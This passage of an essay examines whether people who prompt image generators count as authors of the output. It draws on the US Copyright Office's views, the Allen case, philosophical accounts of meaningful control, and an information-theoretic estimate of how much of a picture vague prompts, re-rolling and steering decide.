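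Other commenters compared prompting to nature photography with a stationary camera. The photographer sets up a camera beside a trail and cannot control when a deer walks into the frame or which way it looks, but the photograph may still be eligible for copyright. The Office answers that the protection rests mainly on the angle, location, speed and exposure the photographer chose when setting up the camera, and possibly on later editing.

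This comparison fits Ben better than the Pollock one does. The photographer may come home with hundreds of frames, most of them empty, and keep one. She doesn't use her body to make the picture, and she may be asleep when the shutter opens. Even so, everything in the frame except the deer is there because of where she put the camera. To match Ana's case, she would have to ask for "a moody forest picture" and leave the choice of forest, camera and spot to somebody else.

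Danny Friedmann, a legal scholar, accuses the Office of a double standard. He thinks it expects AI users to have a fully formed conception and total control, which painters and photographers often don't have. His criticism fits some of the Office's reasoning. In its experiment with the bespectacled cat, the Office emphasised that the prompt hadn't specified the breed, colouring or expression, but a photographer who snaps a stray cat doesn't choose those either.

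A photographer's copyright does not cover the parts of a picture that came from luck. Allen cited a 2013 case, *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television*, to support his argument about lucky photographs. The photograph in that case showed a father carrying his daughter piggyback outside a church. The Copyright Office replied that the court had found the photographer's copyright did not cover the pose, the clothes, the things they were carrying, or the church against a bright blue sky.

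So someone who leaves most things to chance can still be an author, but not of the things they left to chance. This seems a sensible rule for generated pictures too. The photographer outside the church could point to features he had settled, such as the framing and the light. Allen might be able to do the same if he showed his prompts. Ana would have trouble naming one, since "dreamy" and "retro" leave the framing, the light and everything else open.

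### Prompts with enough detail

Three copyright professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag, told the Copyright Office that a person who instructs a system in enough detail for the output to reflect their original conception should count as the author of that output. They thought that sophisticated prompts specifying the details of an image ought to be enough.

Suppose Ana had written a page describing her poster, with a steamer at the lower left, three plumes of smoke, a curving promenade with a single empty deckchair, a sky that goes from coral to grey, and thin white lettering along the sea wall. Suppose also that the system gave her everything she described. The professors would consider her the author because the poster reflects what she had in mind, but the Office would not, because the system still determined how the deckchair was drawn and could have drawn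 it in many other ways.

The two sides disagree about whether an author has to control how her instructions are carried out, or whether it is enough that the result matches a sufficiently detailed plan. The Office's strongest evidence is that the same prompt gives many different outputs. The Kernochan Center, a copyright research centre at Columbia University, adds that if a prompt's author could claim every output it might lead to, she would come uncomfortably close to owning a method of making pictures, which US law doesn't allow. But Ana could limit her claim to the one poster that exists, and to the features of it that came from her page.

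That more modest claim seems right and is close to the thin copyright that Sookman proposes. The professors' version goes further and makes her the author of "the resulting work", including the drawing of a deckchair that she only mentioned, though writing "she enters in a red dress" in a play doesn't make the playwright the author of the dress.

Even some of the Office's allies don't go as far as it does. The Authors Guild, which compared repeated prompting to a roulette wheel, allowed that in rare cases a prompt could be detailed enough for authorship. So did Gervais, who gave the example of the elephant in the gallery. The Motion Picture Association warned against a rule that prompts can never suffice, since they might become much more detailed as the technology improves. Nearly all of them would agree about Ana, but they differ over the page with the deckchair.

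Edward Lee, a law professor, filed a brief supporting Allen on September 3, 2025, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*. On his blog, ChatGPT Is Eating the World, he had welcomed the Copyright Office's willingness to credit people who select and edit parts of a generated image. But he disagreed that selecting and editing could be separated from repeated prompting.

In the Office's own example, a Midjourney user asks for a "meadow trail lithograph", picks one of the results, marks an area of it with a freehand tool and asks for a "meadow stream lithograph". Midjourney redraws only the marked area, adding a stream where the user wanted one. The Office says that tools like this can let people control where individual elements go. Lee can fairly ask why this should count when re-prompting doesn't, since in both cases the person looks at a result, judges it and asks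 again, and the software draws the stream.

Lee is right that there is no sharp line between the two, and Allen's variations are a good example of a middle case. There is still a difference, because a user who marks an area decides where the stream goes and that everything else stays the same, while someone who only rewrites the prompt decides neither. Lee's argument works well for people who carry something forward from one version to the next, but it doesn't obviously help Ben, who started over 200 times.

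It doesn't help Ana, and Lee doesn't seem to think it should. He told the Office that a one- or two-word prompt was unlikely to meet even the minimum standard for copyright. Ana's prompt had four words, but she used two of them only to name the kind of thing she wanted.

### What Duchamp was the author of

Someone who mainly chooses can't base a claim to authorship on detailed instructions, and the best precedent for choosing comes from art rather than law. Marcel Duchamp selected ordinary manufactured objects and presented them as art, calling them "readymades". They included a bottle rack, a snow shovel and a urinal he titled *Fountain*. He signed the urinal "R. Mutt" and sent it to a New York exhibition, whose organisers kept it out despite having promised to show work by anyone who paid the fee. An unsigned editorial in *The Blind Man*, a magazine Duchamp helped to publish, said it did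 not matter whether Mr Mutt had made the fountain with his own hands, because "He CHOSE it".

If Duchamp could make a urinal his own artwork by choosing it, perhaps Ben can do the same with a poster. In one respect Ben's claim is stronger, because his request caused the poster to be made, whereas the factory would have made the urinal without Duchamp.

Whether Duchamp's *Fountain* supports this case depends on what he authored. The philosopher Arthur Danto pointed out that *Fountain* has qualities, such as impudence and wit, that an identical urinal in a warehouse lacks. Those qualities come from Duchamp's decision to enter this object, under that title, in a show that claimed to have no jury. The original urinal soon disappeared, and in 1964 Duchamp authorised replicas that museums now exhibit as *Fountain*. This would be hard to explain if his work had been the original piece of porcelain.

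If Ben's chosen poster were still unnoticed among the other 799, it would be just as dreamy and well composed, because Ben noticed those merits but did not create them. Duchamp's choice gave people something new to admire or resent in the object, but Ben's doesn't seem to have done so. Duchamp also said later that he had picked his readymades out of visual indifference, without regard to good or bad taste, whereas Ben picked the poster that looked best.

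Ben's choosing still has some value, and choosing several things can amount to more. In the case of *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book that Kristina Kashtanova illustrated with Midjourney, the Office accepted Kashtanova as the author of the text and of the selection and arrangement of the images and text, but not of the individual images. The Office generally won't register a compilation of only two or three things, because so little selection goes into it. If Ben picked 20 of his posters and arranged them to tell a story, he would have a decent claim to the sequence. Bennett Miller's exhibition of 20 images seems closer to this than to a single poster.

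Ana did not choose among posters at all. She saw one and didn't click again, and she isn't offering it as conceptual art.

### Does anyone defend the vague prompt?

Hardly anyone argues that a single vague prompt is enough for authorship, and even some companies that sell generative systems don't. Boomy, a music generator, told the U.S. Copyright Office in a joint comment with a music publisher that it was difficult to imagine how a single prompt with a complex output could be a basis for copyright. Adobe, which makes Firefly, said that a prompt represents an idea and that the system's expression of the idea isn't copyrightable. One might have expected these companies to say the opposite, since they have an interest in telling customers that they own what they generate.

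Allen doesn't defend it either. He stresses that his picture did not come from "the mere input of a few prompts", and he accepts that some AI images deserve no protection, such as those from a system that writes its own prompt and then makes a picture from it. That is close to what happens when Ana types four words and a language model expands them into a hundred before the image generator starts.

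One possible defence is that asking is itself becoming the creative part. Lemley (2024), in *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down*, predicts that creativity will increasingly lie in asking the right questions, and thinks this will put heavy strain on the distinction between idea and expression. Even a short prompt can be clever. If Ana had asked for "a travel poster for a town that drowned" instead of a "dreamy retro travel poster", she would have decided hardly more about the picture, but she would deserve credit for the idea. Her prompt is weak because countless people have asked for the same thing, not because it is short, so an argument that rewards good questions gives her little support.

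Another defence is Allen's complaint that if neither the machine nor the person guiding it is the author, there is a "black hole" where the owner should be. There is no owner in that case, but works without a copyright owner are common in law. Nobody owned the copyright in the old paintings in the *Catalda* case, so engravers could use them.

The remaining defence is economic, and it applies to Ana because it doesn't depend on what she did. IPWatchdog's *Professors Press SCOTUS to Affirm Copyright Protection for AI-Created Works* (2025) summarises a brief that a group of professors filed in support of Thaler when he asked the Supreme Court to hear his case. They argued that the Copyright Office's rules are unworkable and discourage innovation, and noted that no American court had yet granted copyright in an AI-generated work, even where a person had contributed a lot. They also cited forecasts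 of AI's economic impact, including Goldman Sachs's forecast of a 7% rise in global GDP.

Those forecasts are about AI as a whole, so they don't show how much of the growth depends on copyright in the outputs. The Office considered whether extra protection would encourage people to make more works, and concluded that nobody had made the case for it. The incentive argument is especially weak for vague prompts, because Ana's poster took her a few seconds and she would have typed the words even without copyright.

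It is also an argument about who should hold the rights, and the law can give rights to people who did not make the work. American employment rules already do this for film studios. Congress could decide, for economic reasons, to give Ana the copyright in her poster. That would let her stop a stranger from printing it on mugs, but it would not change how much say she had in how the poster looks.

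## The view that authorship depends on whose reasons shape the work

Cao thinks a person has a better claim to authorship when their own judgements and reasons shape the work. Someone who decides the theme, the structure, and what would count as a good result, but leaves all the drawing to the software, therefore has a better claim than someone who types hundreds of prompts and picks the final picture but does little more than react to what the system offers. On this view, neither Allen's 624 prompts nor his final choice makes him an author. Who had the first idea and how much anyone did by hand aren't decisive either.

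A reason here is anything that counts, for the person, in favour of one version over another. "The promenade should be empty, because the town is empty in winter" is a reason, and so is a feeling that something is wrong with the left side of the picture. Reasons matter to Cao because an author must answer for a work, which means defending it, responding to challenges, and revising or withdrawing it if necessary.

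### A cat in boots

Cao adapts the idea of meaningful human control, which philosophers developed for automated systems such as weapons and self-driving cars. They wanted to know when a person controls a machine rather than merely being present with a button to press. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, as an emergency brake does if it stops the car for a child but not for a plastic bag. Tracing requires that the system's behaviour lead back to some identifiable person who understands what the system can do and what their own role is.

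Tracking is too easy to satisfy when the machine makes pictures. Cao imagines a user who asks for a cat in boots and gets one. The system has responded perfectly, but the request gave it almost no reasons to respond to. The user can run the prompt again, adjust the settings and choose among many candidates, but every candidate comes from the range of pictures that the model, its default style and its interface make easy to get. After enough rounds, the system may shape the user's taste toward whatever it tends to produce.

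Cao thinks personalisation can make this worse. A platform predicts what the user will like from past choices, the user accepts the prediction, and that acceptance becomes data for the next one. But a record that somebody used to like blue doesn't explain why this picture should be blue. Cao doesn't measure how often people get stuck in this loop, and acknowledges that personalisation can also help people express themselves.

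Tracking can also be too strict. In its original form, it assumes that the person has reasons before the machine starts. Artists often find out what they want by looking at something they don't want, so a test that compared the finished picture with the original plan would fail many good painters. Cao therefore proposes following a person's reasons as they change, and calls this dynamic-reflexive tracking.

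### Four conditions for Ana, Ben and Cara

Cao's version has four conditions, plus a modest form of tracing:

1. The person's reasons can form and change during the work, in response to what turns up.
2. The person weighs those changes, and accepts, rejects or rethinks them, instead of drifting along with the output. Cao calls this reflective uptake.
3. The new reasons alter the later course of the work.
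4. The person can reject what the system offers and take the work in a direction that it did not propose.

Ana stopped at the first picture and never redirected the work, so her reasons had no time to change. She looked at the poster and liked it, which is a small amount of reflection, but this didn't affect the poster because it was already finished.

The conditions are ambiguous because Cao words several of them as things that must be possible. Ana could have clicked again or asked for something quite different, so if possibility were enough, she would pass much of the test, as would nearly everyone else who uses an image generator. Elsewhere Cao asks whether a person's reasons "actually shaped the work", and only this stricter reading separates Ana from Cara.

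On this view, whether Ben counts as an author depends on what happened between his first run and his 200th. If he kept typing variations of the same phrase and took the prettiest picture, his reasons never changed, because he wanted a pretty poster throughout. Suppose instead that the 30th batch included a poster with a deserted promenade, and he realised that he wanted a resort out of season. He began asking for closed shutters and turning down lovely sunny pictures. Here Ben formed a new reason, endorsed it, and let it change what he did next.

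Even then, Ben has some trouble meeting the fourth condition. He can ask for a bleak resort, but Cao points out that rejecting an output may not change the system's underlying bias, and later outputs may return to the same default style. Ben also starts afresh on every run, so he can keep the theme without keeping any particular shutter.

For mixed cases like this, Cao sensibly holds that people who give someone a particular share of the credit should be able to explain how that person's judgement shaped the relevant decisions. So the second Ben can claim the idea of the empty resort and perhaps the mood, but not the drawing of the steamer if he would have accepted almost any steamer.

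Cara passes fairly easily. Suppose the generator turns the steamer in her sketch into a small ferry. She hadn't planned this, but she decides that a ferry suits the town better, moves the pier to fit it, and repaints the funnel. The software's change altered her reasons, which then shaped the rest of the poster. She also knows which parts she drew herself, roughly as tracing requires. She may never have thought about some patch of sea, and her claim to that part is no better than Ana's.

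Cao also offers a list of questions for creators, adapted from those venture capitalists ask founders. One is what kind of output they would reject even if it looked impressive. Cara and the second Ben could answer that, but Ana would probably have to make up an answer.

### Creativity as something a person achieves

Part of this view comes from the philosopher Berys Gaut, who treats creativity as an achievement by an agent. In *The Philosophy of Creativity* (2010), Gaut argues that a creative person must make something new and valuable, and must do so with what he calls flair, which involves a purpose, some understanding, and the judgement to evaluate the task at hand. This rules out pure accidents and purely mechanical searches. The first Ben's search is close to mechanical, although he does evaluate the pictures at the end.

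Helliwell, in *Can AI create with flair*, argues that an AI system could have flair if skill can take the place of understanding, but leaves open whether flair depends on agency. Even if Helliwell is right, Ana's claim gets no stronger, because the flair in her poster might not be hers. Currie and Turner, in *Creativity Without Agency*, use examples from evolution to explore whether creativity requires praiseworthy agency. If it doesn't, that is a problem for Gaut's definition, but less of one for Cao, who separates the creativity of a work from the question of who created it. If evolution is creative, a peacock's tail can be a creative product without having an author.

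Motoarcă concludes in *AI, Copyright, and Pseudo Art* that if anyone is entitled to the copyright in AI-generated art under American law, it is the AI, but would leave such works in the public domain for now on policy grounds. Millett's ruling in the *Thaler* case has since rejected machine authorship under the US statute, but Motoarcă's conclusion shows how little some readers of the law think a prompter contributes.

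### "Draw me a sheep"

The legal scholars Ginsburg and Budiardjo gave a related account in *Authors and Machines* (2019), before image generators became popular. They define an author as someone who both conceives a work and controls its execution. Conceiving a work means forming a detailed creative plan, not just a general idea, and executing it means giving that plan a concrete form.

Their main example comes from Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, in which a boy orders a stranded pilot to draw him a sheep. The pilot draws a scrawny one, and the boy is not its author. If the boy had specified the colour, the length and curl of the fleece, and whether the mouth was open, he might have shared the authorship. To be the sole author, he would have needed a pilot who made no expressive choices, which is unlikely when someone draws by hand.

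Ginsburg and Budiardjo also discuss JukeDeck, a music generator that let users pick things like the tempo, genre and instruments. They imagine a simpler version that offers only classical, rock and jazz. They argue that this version is really three machines in one, and that choosing a genre only decides which machine to switch on. Ana's "retro" works much like one of those genre choices.

They would not treat Ana's generator exactly like JukeDeck, because she can type anything she likes. In their view, a machine's designers author its output if they could have anticipated everything a user might ask for. Otherwise, their creative plan is incomplete. But a user who tells a general-purpose drawing machine to draw a sheep isn't the author either, because the instruction affects what the machine depicts and not how it turns the request into a drawing. The drawing then has no author. Tushnet (2018),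 responding to an earlier version of the article, thought she would probably find works authorless more readily than they do.

Like Cao, Ginsburg and Budiardjo allow a plan to develop along the way, so a novelist whose story changes direction during the writing is still its author. They differ from Cao over execution, holding that a person with a complete conception but no influence over how it takes physical form is not an author. Ana would therefore seem not to be an author even if she typed in a page of instructions as detailed as the one about the deckchair and simply accepted the result.

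Their discussion of a drawing robot called Paul shows why this may be too strict. The artist Patrick Tresset built Paul to sketch portraits in a style like his own. Ginsburg and Budiardjo think that someone who sits a friend in front of Paul's camera is the author of the sketch, because she chooses the distance, the framing and the friend's expression. But they think that if Paul worked from uploaded image files, its sketches might have no author, because the user couldn't influence how Paul converted the file. If Cara poses the friend, takes a photograph and uploads it, the sketch shows the same framing and expression as it would if Paul had used its camera. She has no say in how Paul draws its lines in either case, so it is hard to see why she should be the author of only one of the sketches. Asking whose reasons shaped the sketch gives the same answer in both cases.

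### People who can't draw

Cao's view is more welcoming to people who have something to express but lack the technique. Cao describes a person who can't paint but makes very fine observations about people's lives and relationships. Because this person already has creative judgement, software that supplies the technical skill may let them be the author of a picture for the first time.

This is why Cao distinguishes outsourcing execution from outsourcing judgement. When you outsource execution, someone or something else carries out a decision you have made, and you can compare the result with what you wanted and send it back. Ginsburg and Budiardjo give the example of the sculptor Alexander Calder, who relied on a metalworking shop to build his enormous sculptures. The foreman recalled redoing the work until Calder was pleased with it. When you outsource judgement, someone else decides what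 to aim for and whether the result is any good, so you have nothing to compare it with.

Suppose Cara had no sketch and couldn't draw. She asks for a ferry at the pier, thinks it looks too grand, and has the system make it smaller and rustier because the town was never rich. She keeps that ferry and moves on to the sky. She has drawn no more than Ana has, but the poster shows a poor town's ferry because she wanted one. Ana could have used the same software and accepted the grand ferry without thinking about it.

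The distinction isn't perfectly clean. Chiang's point about novels applies here, because some judgements, such as how heavy a shadow should be, only come up while drawing. Someone who never draws will leave many of these to the software. This weakens her claim to those details, but I would not expect anyone to deny that the ferry is her work.

### Does chance break the link?

Elmahjub (2025), in *The algorithmic muse and the public domain*, rejects any view that directing a generator makes someone the author of its raw output. Elmahjub, a law professor who argues from the philosophy of copyright, thinks the system's reliance on probability breaks the causal chain between what a person intends and what appears in the work, so a prompt is more like a starting condition than an instruction. Elmahjub argues that people who base authorship on the user's control mistake influence for authorship,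 and counts Ginsburg and Budiardjo among them, which is odd given their conclusion about the sheep.

The objection works well against Ana and the first Ben, but less well against someone who keeps what she likes at each step, because chance then affects only the part she is currently changing. Unpredictability alone can't break the link, as the example of the photographer beside the deer trail showed. Elmahjub accepts that human contributions to AI-generated works may deserve protection, so the two sides might agree about Cara and her sketch, though they would still disagree about the Cara who can't draw.

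### *Meshwerks* and the final product

In *Meshwerks v. Toyota*, a U.S. federal appeals court wrote that to assess originality "we look only at the final product, not the process". The Copyright Office quotes this against Allen. If only the product counts, it shouldn't matter whose reasons shaped it, which seems to make Cao's inquiry irrelevant, at least in court.

*Meshwerks, Inc. v. Toyota Motor Sales U.S.A., Inc.* concerned digital models of Toyota's cars and trucks for an advertising campaign. Meshwerks, a subcontractor, covered each vehicle with a grid of tape and measured it with a mechanical arm. Software joined the measurements into a wire frame, which Meshwerks's staff corrected by hand. The company estimated that about 90% of the data points came from this handwork, and each vehicle took 80 to 100 hours. Gorsuch (2008) ruled that the models had no copyright because they were very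 good copies of vehicles that Toyota had designed.

But Gorsuch relied on the parties' purpose in making the models as well as on the models themselves. The copyright scholar Patry (2008) considered that purpose critical to the ruling, together with the fact that another firm had made all the decisions about lighting, shading and angle. Both are facts about how the work came about. Originality also requires that the author did not copy the work, and nobody can establish that from the work alone. One of two identical posters might be original and the other traced from it.

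The line about the final product makes more sense as a point about effort, like the one in *Feist*. A court still has to find out where the expression came from. The Copyright Office itself dismissed Allen's hours of prompting but reviewed how he made the picture.

The result in *Meshwerks* fits Cao's view rather well. The staff did most of the work by hand, and skilfully, but they were trying to match decisions that Toyota's designers had already made. The Cara who can't draw is in the opposite position, since she makes the decisions and does none of the handwork.

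### Reasons that nobody can see

A person's reasons for making a work are harder to check than the hours they spent on it. Ben might find the deserted promenade in his last batch, love it, and claim he had wanted a resort out of season all along. Cao accepts that people do this, but answers that a reason counts only if it made a difference while the work was under way. If Ben's supposed interest in empty resorts never affected what he typed or rejected, it didn't shape the poster.

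Sometimes there is evidence for this. Cao suggests comparing people's accounts with their revision histories, rejections and changes of direction, and a generator's prompt log may preserve more of this evidence than most painters leave behind. But a log can only show that Ben changed his prompt after the 30th batch, which he might have done because he was bored.

Cao doesn't present the questions for creators as a strict test. Someone may explain their decisions well without having controlled the work, or control it well but struggle to explain anything. Cao also doesn't offer the four conditions as a test for copyright, and they would be impractical as one. The U.S. Copyright Office examines about half a million applications a year, and its examiners can't interview every applicant about how their reasons developed.

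### Habit and accident

Many artists would do badly in such an interview. A cartoonist who has drawn the same dog for thirty years doesn't think about the shape of its nose each time. Cao replies that people needn't put their reasons into words. A sense that something looks wrong is enough if it shows up consistently in what they reject and revise, and if they could reflect on it later.

The view can also cover accidents, like the engraver's slip. Ginsburg and Budiardjo retell Plutarch's story of a painter who couldn't get the foam on a horse's mouth right, threw a sponge at the picture in a rage, and produced perfect foam. He had a reason to keep it, because it suited the rest of the picture.

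Another, more generous answer doesn't depend on deliberation. In *Creativity, Spontaneity, and Merit*, the philosopher Antti Kauppinen observes that the usual theories of credit grew out of moral praise and blame and stress things like effort and control, which makes it puzzling that a poet can deserve credit for a poem that came to her spontaneously. He starts from a character in a Sally Rooney novel who takes a compliment to mean that there is something beautiful about the way she thinks and feels, and he argues that she is right about something important. If so, artists can deserve credit for work that shows their own way of seeing things, whether or not they thought hard about it.

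The cartoonist's habits determine how the dog's nose looks, but Ana's habits don't determine how the poster looks. This is so even though "dreamy" may well have come to her spontaneously too.

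## How much of the result a vague prompt decides

A person's reasons are hard to observe, but we can roughly measure how much of a picture that person decided, using bits, a unit from information theory. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of eight equally likely options takes three bits, because three such questions narrow eight options down to one.

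### A poster with 20 features

Suppose a travel poster has 20 features, such as the position of the steamer, the colour of the sky and the shape of the letters, each with eight options. Choosing one of eight options takes 3 bits, so specifying the whole poster takes 60 bits, enough to pick one poster out of about a billion billion. Ana's prompt fixes two features, the mood and the period style, so it supplies 6 bits and the generator supplies the other 54.

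Ben starts with the same 6 bits and then chooses among 800 pictures. Choosing one of N pictures adds at most log₂(N) bits, which is about 9.6 for 800 pictures, so he decides at most 15.6 of the 60 bits. If he insisted on three more features, he would expect to find one or two suitable posters among his 800, because any particular combination of three appears in one poster out of 512. If he insisted on four more, he would have less than a one-in-five chance of finding any. If he had a complete poster in mind, he would have to look at about 18 quadrillion pictures to find it.

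Now suppose the generator shows him four versions of one poster, he picks the best, and the next four versions build on it. Each choice supplies up to log₂(4) = 2 bits, and these add up because he keeps what he settled earlier. After 27 rounds and 108 pictures, he could have settled all 54 remaining bits. Choosing the best of 108 unrelated pictures would have supplied up to 6.8 bits.

For n rounds of four pictures, the most that a person can settle by choosing is:

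- re-rolling: log₂(4n) bits
- steering: 2n bits

Ben gains one more bit each time he doubles his number of re-rolls, whether from 10 to 20 or from 10,000 to 20,000, but doubling the rounds of steering doubles the bits. The Copyright Office's view that re-rolling gives people more to choose from without giving them more control is therefore nearly right. Re-rolling does add some control, but so slowly that it soon stops being worth the trouble.

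Adding words to a prompt takes much less effort than looking through extra pictures. If Ben adds "deserted promenade" to his prompt and the generator draws one, he has fixed a feature worth three bits. To gain as much by choosing, he would have had to look at eight times as many pictures. So it matters a lot whether he learns anything from the early batches. The same is true of Jason Allen's 624 prompts. Choosing one of roughly 2,500 pictures is worth at most 11.3 bits, less than four features of the imaginary poster, and his single round of variations adds two more bits. Anything else he decided came through the wording of his prompts, which he won't show anyone.

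The 27 rounds are a best case in which each set of four divides the remaining possibilities evenly. The four versions also have to differ in ways Ben cares about. If they differ only in the shape of a cloud he never noticed, keeping one isn't much of a decision.

### Why more bits can mean less control

The numbers 20 and 8 are invented. With a list of 200 features, Ana's two would come to 1% of the poster instead of 10%, so neither percentage means much on its own. The difference between re-rolling and steering doesn't depend on the invented numbers, because the contribution from re-rolling grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, while the contribution from steering grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

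The example is also unfair to Ana because it treats the features as independent, when "retro" affects the colours, lettering and shapes together. Suppose her words cut the options for each of the other 18 features from eight to four. That would add 18 bits and bring her total to 24 out of 60, compared with Ben's 15.6 on the original count. But Ana couldn't say which four skies or which four kinds of lettering were left. She influenced those features through associations in the training pictures that she may know nothing about.

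A choice gives a person control only if she can foresee, at least roughly, what difference it will make. Choosing one of Midjourney's about four billion seed numbers takes 32 bits, over five times as many as Ana supplied with her words in the original example. But someone who types 2,718,281,828 has no idea how that number will affect the poster.

Bits don't measure artistic worth either. A screenful of random static takes more bits to specify than a painting of the same size, but few people would prefer to look at it. Emptying the promenade takes three bits and might make Ana's poster memorable, while fixing the positions of 18 pebbles on the beach would take many more and change nothing important. Counting instructions is therefore not enough to judge creativity. Oppenlaender (2022) argues in *The Creativity of Text-to-Image Generation* that judging the finished product alone is not enough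 for generated images either. The paper includes a picture that Midjourney made from the words "art on the wall".

### Measuring human contribution to a text

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, turned a count of this kind into a measurement for writing. A language model can assign a probability to any passage. The less probable the passage, the more information it contains, so its information content is I(y) = −log p(y), where y is the passage. If x is the person's prompt, I(y|x) = −log p(y|x) is the information that remains once the model has the prompt. The human contribution is the share that the prompt accounts for:

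φ = (I(y) − I(y|x)) / I(y)

For Ana's imaginary poster this gives (60 − 54) / 60, or 10%.

The team collected 2,000 examples each of news articles, poems, patent abstracts and scientific paper abstracts. Language models then either polished the full text or wrote a new one from a summary, a title or, except for the poems, a subject of about three or four words. The scores fell in that order, from polished texts to those written from a subject. In a test on real conversations with ChatGPT, one editing request scored 92.86% and one request for creative writing scored 16.14%.

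Three people also compared 1,500 pairs of results and judged which of each pair contained more human contribution. They agreed with the measure 95.93% of the time. The researchers left out pairs whose scores differed by 0.1 or less, so this figure is a little higher than it would be for all pairs. Still, it suggests that the formula measures something people recognise.

φ is a poor test of authorship because it measures how much information came from the input, not who wrote the input. Someone who pastes in a stranger's poem and asks for a light polish will score very high. Ben's 799 rejections don't affect the score, because the formula uses only the prompt and the finished text. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that selecting and editing may matter for copyright, and they warn against equating their measure with creativity or originality. They tested it only on text. The gap between influencing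 the result and controlling it would probably be wider for pictures, where one style word can change the whole image.

### What people type

Most prompts in the public logs are longer than Ana's. *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (Xie, Pan and colleagues, 2023) covers about 145,000 Midjourney prompts and 2.2 million prompts for Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, all from the tools' early days. The median length was 20 terms for Midjourney and 26 for Stable Diffusion, counting punctuation marks as terms.

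Many people used the same terms, however. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025), in *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied about six million prompts from CivitAI, a site where people share versions of Stable Diffusion, between October 2023 and April 2024. Exact repeats made up 40–50% of submissions. More than 9,000 people used close variants of one formula that included "masterpiece", "best quality", "cinematic light" and "8k". Someone who copies that formula submits a long prompt, but most of its words add little beyond a request for high quality.

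Such formulas also make the pictures more alike. Prompts that shared at least 16 of 20 terms produced more similar images than prompts that shared 10 to 15, though the correlation between shared wording and similar pictures was moderate, at 0.33. Pictures made from the most popular formula often showed women with blue eyes, although the prompt mentioned only blonde hair. Thousands of people left eye colour unspecified, and the model often filled it in the same way.

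One user in the Stable Diffusion log behaved like Ben, submitting the same prompt 1,010 times. It asked for colourful work in the manner of the sculptor Lynda Benglis. With one picture per run, choosing the best would have contributed about 10 bits. Xie, Pan and colleagues class this kind of repetition, along with deliberately vague requests, as exploratory prompting, in which people use the system's randomness to see what is possible. Others explored by swapping one word for another, such as "cat" for "dog" or "red" for "blue". At the vaguest extreme, 133 people typed only "dream", though some were probably just trying out the software.

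Ben was unusually persistent compared with the users in these logs. The median session lasted four or five prompts, and people typically changed three to five terms from one prompt to the next. So the usual approach fell somewhere between Ana's and Ben's.

*Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music* (Casini, Cros Vila and colleagues, 2025) covers 101,953 songs that users of the generators Suno and Udio published between May and October 2024. About 41,000 came with prompts, whose median length was around 80 characters. Many were lists of genres and moods, such as "modern country, contemporary folk, introspective, melodic, bittersweet". Given that list, the generator still has to supply the tune, chords, rhythm, arrangement and performance, as well as any lyrics the user didn't write. In Suno's basic mode, a language model wrote both the lyrics and the style tags. Udio also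 had a button that filled the prompt box with a randomly generated request, so a user could publish a song without choosing even its mood.

### Prompting as a skill

However, research on prompting skill shows that people can get better at determining the result with words. *Prompting AI Art* (Oppenlaender, Linder and Silvennoinen, 2023) reports three studies run in 2022 with 227 participants in all, most of them new to image generators. In the first, participants rated prompts and pictures without knowing which belonged together. They could tell promising prompts from poor ones, rating them 3.87 and 2.78 out of 5 on average.

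In the second study, 125 people wrote three prompts each for "digital artworks". They described vivid scenes, such as a white puppy chasing a ball twice its size, but almost none of them mentioned style. Ana's prompt, by contrast, names a style and leaves the scene open. Fifty of the participants then saw the pictures and revised their prompts. The researchers held the seed constant, so any change in the pictures came from the new wording. A third of the sets of pictures improved, about half stayed the same and 15% got worse.

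Oppenlaender and colleagues conclude that prompting is a skill people have to learn. But their participants revised their prompts only once, with a generator that was crude by today's standards, so the study is better evidence of what beginners leave out than of what they could eventually learn.

*Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 professional artists with 49 laypeople of similar education. Participants had 30 words and two minutes to make an image generator copy a picture as closely as possible. In a second task, they had to make something as different from the picture as possible, starting from a fixed opening phrase. The artists did better at both tasks, but the differences were small. In the copying task, the artists averaged about 0.9 on a similarity scale, and the laypeople scored 0.03 lower.

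The artists' advantage suggests that knowing how to look at pictures helps a person describe them. The researchers also gave the same tasks to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It did about as well as the artists at copying images and better on average at making different ones, although people made the best individual images. A good prompt is therefore evidence of skill only if a person wrote it.

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024), tested how people adapt their prompts. It asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target picture in ten attempts, with a bonus for the best. The generator kept no memory of earlier attempts, so each one started from scratch. Some participants used DALL-E 2 and others its successor, DALL-E 3, without knowing which model they had.

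People using the newer model came about a fifth of a standard deviation closer to the target. When the researchers ran the prompts written for the old model through the new one, they got 51% of that gain. The rest came from the users, who had noticed that the new model responded to detail and wrote prompts that were 24% longer on average. Those longer prompts gave no significant benefit when the researchers ran them through the old model.

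This helps Ben's case a little, since people without special training adapted their words to the software and got closer to what they wanted. But everyone in the experiment had a definite target, whereas Ana had none to get closer to.

A third group used DALL-E 3 with its usual setup, in which GPT-4 rewrites prompts without showing the user. The rewriting removed 58% of the newer model's advantage, because it added details nobody had asked for or slightly changed the meaning. Automatic detail gets in the way of people who know what they want, but it helps those who don't mind what they get, and it might well have made Ana's poster prettier.

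### When the four pictures are nearly the same

The estimate of 9.6 bits for Ben assumed 800 unrelated pictures, but generators tend to return similar ones. In Eisenmann and colleagues' experiment, each prompt produced four variants. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity among them was 0.93 in the copying task and 0.91 in the other task. Artists were no better than laypeople at choosing the most suitable of the four, and the researchers note that the variants differed little.

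Studies of FLUX, a more recent family of image generators, point to the same conclusion. *POET* (2025) generated pictures for 1,000 prompts and found limited variation among pictures from the same prompt. *VisualPrompter* (2025) tried five seeds on more than a thousand prompts and concluded that the seed can change a picture's layout but has little effect on what it depicts. It based this on average scores for how well the pictures matched their prompts, which could hide differences between individual pictures. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) presents a method that gives FLUX pictures more varied layouts and colours while barely changing how well they match the text. So ordinary sampling seems to leave out many pictures that would fit the prompt about as well.

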